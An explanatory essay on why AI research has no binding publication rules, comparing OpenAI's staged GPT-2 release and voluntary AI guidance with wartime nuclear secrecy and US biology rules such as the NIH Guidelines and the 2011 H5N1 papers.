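# Why AI research has no binding, field-wide rules on publication

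## What would a binding publication rule be, and what does AI have instead?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research aims to build computer systems that do things people use intelligence for, such as writing, translating or recognising a face. Most of it is now machine learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers usually share their results quickly and in full. They put papers online, often before peer review, and many also release their code, data and finished systems. Some of those results could help people do harm. The same is true in nuclear physics and biology, which both have rules on sensitive research backed by law or public funding. Machine learning instead has voluntary guidance, conference checklists and companies' private policies.

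### Terms and tests

Publication here means any public release of research, whether as a paper, a blog post, code, a dataset or a trained model. It includes preprints, which are papers that authors post before or without peer review, in AI mostly on the server arXiv. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from the Partnership on AI, uses the word in the same broad sense because AI research spreads in all these ways. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics, civil-society groups and media organisations.

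A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers release, when, in how much detail and to whom. AI research already has one, and it favours openness. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone, 2019) described strong norms of open sharing alongside growing worry about misuse.

Dual-use research has legitimate aims but yields results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. For example, a technique for swapping faces in video can be used by a film studio or by someone making fake pornography of a former partner. An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A frank discussion of a paper's dangers can itself be an information hazard if it shows a malicious reader how to cause harm.

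A norm can be strong without binding anyone. To count as binding and field-wide, it has to pass three tests:

1. A stated rule says what research it covers, so that authors can tell beforehand whether their paper or model falls under it.
2. Some body is entitled to apply the rule to everyone in the field, whether they work for a university, for a company or alone at home.
3. Breaking the rule brings a penalty, such as the loss of a grant or a prosecution.

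### The GPT-2 case

The best-known attempt to start a norm of restraint in AI passed none of these tests. On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof recounted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019).

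OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. Although it was asking for restraint, the company also gave an argument against any narrow rule when it wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, because the underlying techniques are central to the field.

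In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a series of models from small to large and looking at the effects after each step. It released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. (Its later posts give slightly higher counts for the same models.) In deciding what to release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, what misuse had been seen, and the demand for good uses.

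OpenAI released the next model, with 774 million parameters, in August, together with a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

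OpenAI released the full model in November. According to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model, and the small difference was one reason OpenAI went ahead. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Other groups had already released larger models, but OpenAI completed its staged release to give the field a full example of the process. The release did little to show whether the delay helped, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse could equally mean that the model was never very dangerous.

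Academic researchers in language processing mostly disliked OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the next day, reported their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. Howard, a machine-learning researcher, took the danger more seriously. He estimated that training such a model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay but small groups that might build defences could not. But he also thought a delay of a couple of months would give everyone a chance to prepare. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

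The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had made its decision. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and makes it public afterwards. EFF replied that no manufacturer could issue a fix for fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for full release. It wanted independent researchers to agree on a process before any single laboratory made such decisions. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, a retrospective from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The magazine *The Gradient* published essays on both sides, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language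 Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

These people applied different standards. Some asked whether the model was a scientific advance, others whether it was dangerous, and others whether a company should decide alone. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, whom Crootof quotes, said, "None of us have any consensus on what we're doing". Crootof found that only a few of the many new sets of AI ethics principles allowed that limited release might sometimes be right. She listed ten factors for researchers to weigh, including the size of the harm, its likelihood and whether anyone could reverse it. She then raised the harder question of who should weigh them: the research team, its institution, an independent board, a government or an international organisation.

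For a while, other groups followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back large models. The start-up AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter model on the ground that models of that size were already public. So a norm of sorts spread, even though several groups had replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, but any group could abandon it without penalty. OpenAI also reported trouble talking to other laboratories about unreleased work, because the systems were proprietary and it was often unclear whom to contact.

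### Two attempts at guidance

OpenAI took the subject to the Partnership on AI, which looked for advice that the whole field could use. In May 2020 the Partnership held two public workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a small non-profit. The institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) attributed the lack of norms to fragmentation, with people researching, developing and funding AI in so many settings that their expectations differ and often conflict. In a hypothetical example on the Partnership's project page, a team withholds its training data as a precaution, and a conference then rejects the paper because its policy requires authors to publish all data.

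The Montreal institute made six recommendations:

- tools, such as expert panels, to help with publication decisions;
- extra pages for negative results;
- a network of peers to assess risks;
- impact statements at all conferences;
- publication of expected results before a project starts;
- a reformed peer review.

Under the last of these, it sketched something close to a real rule. Each reviewer would take a list of risks weighted by severity and score each risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood. The reviewer's total would be the sum of each score multiplied by its weight, and the paper's score would be the average of the reviewers' totals. A paper that scored above a fixed threshold would face rejection, a further review by outside experts or stricter conditions.

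The institute did not set the weights or the threshold, which is the hard part. For example, a paper with a remote risk of catastrophe (weight 10, likelihood 1) would score 10, the same as a paper that is almost certain to cause a nuisance (weight 2, likelihood 5). The institute also had no body to run the scheme. It suggested a partnership with the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors and, as far as the institute could tell, had done no work on AI. It conceded that the field had no consensus on the need for restrictions.

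The Partnership on AI published its own white paper a year later, on 6 May 2021. It too made six recommendations, two for each of three groups.

The advice to individual researchers was to report more in their papers: what the work contributes, why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing power it took, to help others judge who could repeat it. They should also make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans, and should commend people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors engage with consequences as part of peer review, and should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full. The experts could ask for cuts, a staged release, or code for vetted users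 only.

Every one of these is a "should". Funders and policymakers, who might have attached conditions to the advice, lay outside the paper's scope.

The Partnership acknowledged several obstacles. Journals could hardly write consistent policies because the field did not agree on what counts as risky research. Journals in stem cell research, by contrast, had been able to follow an international scientific society. Reviewers were already overstretched, and researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. Academic and industrial norms also conflicted, since universities expect openness while companies often keep data and code to themselves. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is withholding something for safety or to protect its property.

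The white paper also argues against penalties, at least poorly designed ones. If a conference rejects papers because of the risks that their authors describe, authors will learn to describe fewer risks. The Partnership therefore wanted to reward candour and to avoid deciding whether to accept a paper based on its author's own list of risks. The argument is sound, but it applies only to penalties based on what authors disclose. A reviewer who assesses the risks independently does not create the same incentive.

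Some follow-up came after 2021, nearly all of it through conferences. In February 2022 the Partnership held a workshop for conference organisers with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The three organisations then published *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), which they offered as a "menu of options". It recorded that many conferences still had no ethics review. One speaker, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had helped run the review at the large AI conference NeurIPS, said that accountability is harder when every conference has different rules. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022), an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, called for a coordinated effort across the community. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ethics reviews for AI research*, researchers connected with the Partnership wrote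 the article, and most journals had no ethics review.

After that, there is less evidence of work on publication norms. In 2026 the Partnership on AI's website listed AI safety, labour and philanthropy among its research areas, but not publication norms. The new projects it announced in July 2026 were about measuring whether organisations keep their commitments. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof.

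### The tests applied in late 2026

Conferences come closest to having a rule with a penalty, because they can reject a paper. NeurIPS uses that power sparingly. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, explained that they had not designed the reviews to punish, and argued for guiding authors instead. They found problems severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance in four submissions on datasets and benchmarks, but other officials made the final decision. Participants were unsure whether a technically sound paper could be rejected for an ethical problem alone.

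Governments have begun to ask for restraint directly. In December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Such a request applies only to the companies that receive it.

| What exists | Rule that says what it covers? | Body that can apply it to everyone? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance, such as that of the Partnership on AI | No, it leaves risk to the judgement of authors and reviewers | No | None |
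| Conference rules, such as those that Luccioni and colleagues describe for 2022 | In part: a list of concerns for reviewers to flag | No, only to papers that authors submit there | Rejection, rarely; the authors can still post a preprint |
| Company policies, such as OpenAI's on GPT-2 | Varies; companies seldom publish the details | No, only to the company's own staff | Whatever the employer can impose |
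| Government requests | Case by case | No, only to those who receive the request | None from the request itself |

None of the four arrangements in the table passes the second test. Even together, they do not make a field-wide rule, because none of them applies to a researcher who works outside the big companies and skips the conferences.

### Explanations to test

Several explanations could account for this. Each is a question that history or current events can help to answer.

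- Did nuclear physics, biology and computer security simply have longer to work out their practices, as the Partnership on AI suggested?
- Do binding controls come only after a focusing event, a sudden and visible shock that forces a problem onto the political agenda, and has AI not yet had one that counts?
- Does it matter that anyone may practise machine learning without a licence that a professional body could take away?
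- Does AI lack gatekeepers, meaning funders, journals, conferences or employers able to stop or delay a publication?
- Do commercial rivalry and the race for priority, the credit for being first, reward speed so heavily that few will wait?
- Is restraint a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back but each gains by going ahead?
- Can anyone write a rule that separates dangerous machine-learning research from the rest?
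- Do AI researchers disagree too deeply about whether publishing is dangerous to accept a common rule?
- Does the law against prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, prevent states from imposing one?

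## How did nuclear physicists come to withhold their results?

Nuclear weapons research in the United States meets all three tests for a binding rule, but physicists began withholding results before any law required it. A few physicists tried to stop publication by private agreement in 1939 and failed, then succeeded in 1940 through a committee with no legal powers. Congress made nuclear secrecy a legal requirement in 1946.

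### The failed agreement of 1939

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron, one of the particles in atomic nuclei, can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If each fission also released neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. So in early 1939, physicists wanted to know whether fission released neutrons, and how many.

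The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters, telegrams and interviews to trace Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy in nuclear physics. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from a patent on the idea, and they disliked secrecy in science.

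In January 1939 Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about withholding results. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris. He raised the possibility of bombs and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to withhold any results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on uranium but not secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

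The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold the work. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait.

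On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a definite plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would prove who was first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group in Washington that also worked on neutrons agreed to withhold future papers.

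Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard cabled back that this work concerned a harmless side effect. But a news agency had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming that work, so the French thought the main facts were leaking out anyway. They later recalled other reasons, including Joliot's belief in the international fellowship of scientists. The team could also hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. And if rivals published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, attributed the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the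 Americans had joined.

The Columbia group then let its papers appear. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thought that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success", which seems generous. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission. By October scientists had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*. A pact might have delayed this work by some months.

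### The Breit committee of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves. The only response came from an admiral, who said in April 1940 that the physicists might censor themselves.

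Szilard was already getting papers withheld, one at a time. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper on reactor design, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a finished doctoral thesis. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that the common form of uranium would turn into a new fissionable element inside a reactor. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Turner also agreed to delay publication.

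This method worked only if Szilard heard of a paper in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed one by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Making neptunium was the first step towards plutonium, but neither man had seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

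By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a more systematic approach at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April and Weart to about the start of June. Either way, the element 93 paper did not prompt it, although the protests helped settle the argument. The council set up a committee under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to cover all research of military interest, and Breit took charge of uranium. In a telephone interview with Weart (AIP, *Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled naming his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

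Editors who were unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of his subcommittee and told the editor their decision. The subcommittee cleared some papers as harmless and let a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a year, according to the National Academy of Sciences, 237 journals were cooperating. Smyth stressed that the arrangement was purely voluntary.

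Withholding results worked in 1940 mainly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The request also came from a national institution this time, and an editor could stop a paper whose authors did not know it was sensitive. The committee did not have to restrain publication alone for long, because most physicists soon joined secret war work and Breit then received almost no papers. *TIME* reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was not secret.

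Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues still got credit for the work they withheld. Early in 1941 they submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, which printed them in April 1946. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) quotes a footnote explaining that they had submitted the work on the date shown and voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

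The effect of the secrecy is harder to judge. According to Ord, German scientists worked out the plutonium idea independently in July 1940, two months after Turner. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, from spies, and only then noticed the published paper on element 93. So the paper that caused the outcry may have done little harm. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known names had vanished from the journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

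### The graphite measurement

People who favour secrecy have a stronger example in a measurement that Fermi and Anderson made in the spring of 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get than the main alternative, heavy water. Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's absorption cross section, the size of the target that each nucleus presents to a neutron, at about 3 millibarns, which was low enough for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

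In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured graphite's neutron absorption cross-section as 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. A German colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium, and the German programme turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart judged that publishing the withheld American measurement for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

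Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Bothe did not measure absorption directly. He measured how far neutrons spread through graphite, a distance *L*, and calculated the absorption cross section from

σ(absorption) = 1 / (3 × *N*² × σ(scattering) × *L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and σ(scattering) is the cross section for neutrons that bounce off instead. Bothe took the scattering figure to be 4 barns, when the modern value is 4.93. Because that figure is in the denominator, his absorption came out roughly a fifth too high. His graphite also contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron absorbs neutrons strongly. He burned some graphite and measured the ash in order to subtract the impurities, but much of the boron had escaped during the burning. Fermi had run into the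 same puzzle two weeks earlier.

The modern value for carbon is 3.15 millibarns, close to Fermi's result. Park and colleagues think he almost certainly reached it by mistake, because he used nearly the same wrong scattering figure and a second error lowered his result. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

The argument also depends on whether Germany could have used the correct figure. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron impurity in April 1941. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was short of coke, the raw material, while the Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. On this account, Germany gave up graphite because it could not make it pure enough, and Fermi's figure would not have helped.

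This weakens Weart's claim but does not fully refute it. If Fermi's figure had appeared in 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his sample from the start, and the army would have had longer to look for better graphite. But Bothe might not have read it. Ord reports that Soviet scientists published a paper on graphite's good properties in the *Physical Review* that same year, and that it seems to have gone unnoticed in the countries that would have gained from it. Withholding the figure was a sensible precaution, but there is little evidence that it was decisive.

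### Secrecy becomes law

In March 1946 John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, prepared to print 18 papers left over from the war. He asked Richard Tolman, who had chaired the declassification committee for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, for advice. Tolman replied that authors and editors had no legal duty to consult anyone, but he mentioned the Espionage Act and thought it prudent to ask. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the letters.

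Congress ended that freedom later in the year with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data that the new Atomic Energy Commission had decided was safe to publish. Restricted data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government, whereas other information is normally not secret until an official classifies it.

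The law applied to anyone who held such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to ten years in prison. Disclosing it with that intent carried up to twenty years, and if the aim was to injure the United States, the jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Besides restricting information, the Act gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants for producing it.

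*Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the rigid controls the army had run for the Manhattan Project. The physicists who worked with Breit's committee in 1940 had agreed to delay publication and expected to publish after the war, but the Act had no end date. The government has occasionally used its power over private citizens. In 1979 it went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the government last classified privately produced information in 2001.

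### What machine learning has in common with physics in 1940

In early 1939 only two groups, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. Machine learning is partly similar, since few companies can afford to train the largest models. But other groups soon replicated GPT-2, and researchers can still post a preprint if a conference rejects their paper.

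The physicists also had a common enemy and could expect the restraint to end with the war. In 2022, Ord compared the bomb with AI and other new technologies, and pointed out that the world was not on the brink of total war and that companies and open academic groups might do much of the work on them. Rivalry between states could still push governments towards secrecy, but an AI researcher who holds back a result today has no obvious date to release it.

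The US government did almost nothing to set up the censorship in 1940, and signed its first uranium research contract under the new National Defense Research Committee only that November. It contributed mainly by hiring the physicists, who then had little left to publish. Governments now take a strong interest in AI, as the National Security Agency's reported request about cryptography shows, but many leading researchers work for companies that have their own reasons to publish or withhold results.

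Breit's subject was narrow enough that a handful of specialists could recognise work on it, and Congress could define restricted data largely by its link to a few physical materials. Even so, McMillan and Abelson missed the significance of their own result. Machine learning does not have as clear a boundary. OpenAI said the techniques underlying GPT-2 were central to the whole field.

The easiest condition to copy would be protecting researchers' credit for work they withhold. A journal or preprint server could record the date it received a manuscript, keep it sealed, and release it years later, much as the *Physical Review* did. That might satisfy a researcher who wants recognition, but it would do less for a company that needs customers or investors now. Joliot's group had a similar worry in 1939 about the money for nuclear power.

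## How did biology get its rules, and do they bind publication?

People who want rules for AI research often point to biology, where US federal rules have governed genetic engineering since 1976. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding. But those rules, and most of the later ones, govern which experiments scientists may do and how safely they must do them. Few cover publication. When the US government tried to keep details out of two papers on bird flu in 2011, it could only ask, and it changed its mind within months.

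### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, tumour virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting.

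About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to end the moratorium and to match precautions to risk instead. Experiments that looked more dangerous would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments still seemed too dangerous to do at all.

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines are binding as a condition of NIH grants (NIH, 2026), not as a law. An institution that takes NIH money and works with recombinant DNA must register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents and violations within 30 days. Companies without federal money could follow the Guidelines voluntarily. In the late 1970s Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

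Berg's group persuaded colleagues to hold back, which Szilard had failed to do in physics in 1939, but Berg was asking for something easier. Szilard wanted physicists to withhold results they already had, while biologists who respected the 1974 moratorium only postponed experiments that their rivals were postponing too. The moratorium also lasted just seven months, until the Asilomar meeting. The organisers of that meeting kept biological weapons off the agenda, so they hardly had to consider whether someone might learn from a published paper how to do harm.

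In August 2026, NIH published a draft replacement for the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from recombinant DNA to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens (organisms that cause disease) and toxins. The rules would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if someone else pays for the project. NIH has no power to compel institutions it does not fund, so it also asked the public how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

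### The anthrax letters and the Fink report

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Rappert (2014) writes in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that until then, people who worried about biological weapons had mostly proposed tighter physical controls on pathogens. Congress's first laws after the attacks took the same approach, tightening the rules on who could hold, move and use dangerous organisms. But some officials and advisers now also wanted to look at what biologists published. George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, said biology had to "lose its innocence".

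Early in 2001, Australian scientists reported an attempt to develop a contraceptive for rodents by adding a gene to mousepox virus. The altered virus killed many of the mice, including vaccinated ones. Readers worried that someone might use the same technique on smallpox.

Many scientists thought that if they did not act, the government would impose something worse. In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. The agreement was voluntary, and some signatories feared that security restrictions would hold back science.

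Later that year a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern":

- making a vaccine ineffective;
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- making a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- making a pathogen spread more easily;
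- changing which species it infects;
- helping it evade diagnosis or detection;
- turning an organism or toxin into a weapon.

It recommended that the existing biosafety committees review such experiments before they began. It stressed the value of open communication and did not propose a censor for finished papers.

In 2004, on the report's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only advise. Nearly all biology could in principle help someone do harm, so in 2007 the board proposed a narrower category than dual-use research. "Dual-use research of concern" meant research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The head of each project would first judge whether it qualified. The government had still not formally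 responded to the proposal when two flu papers reached the board in late 2011.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1, a type of bird flu, rarely infected people, but it had killed about 59% of those with confirmed infections, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), a news report by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and some scientists thought it never would. Two NIH-funded groups tested this on ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

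Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam genetically altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, then passed it from sick ferrets to healthy ones until it could spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the milder flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. The findings could therefore help people who monitor bird flu, but they could also help someone who wanted to combine the mutations deliberately.

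At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier said that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1", as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts, and counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America took notice. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The NSABB reviewed both and unanimously recommended publishing the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. On 20 December, NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) announced that the government had passed these "non-binding recommendations" on to the authors and editors.

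The editors were willing to consider it. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said in a statement quoted by CIDRAP that his journal's answer would depend heavily on a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly agreed" to revise. The board's chair, Paul Keim, did not expect the details to stay secret, and pointed out that the details of nuclear bombs had got out too. He hoped only that withholding them would give work on vaccines and drugs a head start. OpenAI later gave much the same reason for holding back GPT-2.

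In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers began a year-long voluntary moratorium on this kind of experiment. In February the World Health Organization called a meeting at which experts heard unpublished data and concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. Kawaoka and Fouchier then revised their manuscripts, and the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

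The majority concluded that nobody could quickly misuse the revised papers, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. They also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop sharing information about flu if the United States withheld the data. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted that the data would help health officials, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

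The 18 voters disagreed about what the experiment had produced, even though they had all read the manuscript, questioned its author and heard from security experts. An editor or conference reviewer who has to judge a paper alone is unlikely to do better. The board thought such reviews should happen early in a project, before the manuscript is written.

The original plan also lacked a secure system for sharing the omitted details with people who needed them. The government had promised one in December, but in March the board was still calling for it and pointed to complicated legal questions. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the data from flu researchers as well as from terrorists. NIH director Francis Collins accepted the board's new advice in April, which ended the American objection to publication.

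### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still could not safely send his paper to *Science*, because the Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence. European Union rules require one for certain goods and technology that could help someone make weapons. The government argued that a manuscript explaining how to make the virus more contagious counted as such technology, so sending it to a journal abroad was an export. No European government had demanded a permit for a scientific manuscript before.

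Fouchier called this censorship and considered publishing without permission, which could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and he argued that his work qualified. But the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen noted in an interview with Arms Control Law that Fouchier had at other times presented the research as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Scientists have good reason to stress practical uses in grant applications, but doing so may weaken a later claim to the exemption if an export official reads the application.

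Fouchier's team applied for the export licence on 24 April 2012 while maintaining that the work was exempt, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). Three days later, CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he had received it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

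Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that the government had no right to demand a licence. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. In July 2015 an appeal court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds, because the centre had already applied for a licence and received it, so there was nothing to decide. The courts therefore never settled whether the research was basic or whether the licence requirement was lawful. Van der Bruggen said most people assumed that the rule still applied, and that anyone who wanted to challenge it would have to do so before applying for a licence. A researcher in a hurry to publish is unlikely to spend years in court when getting a licence might take three days.

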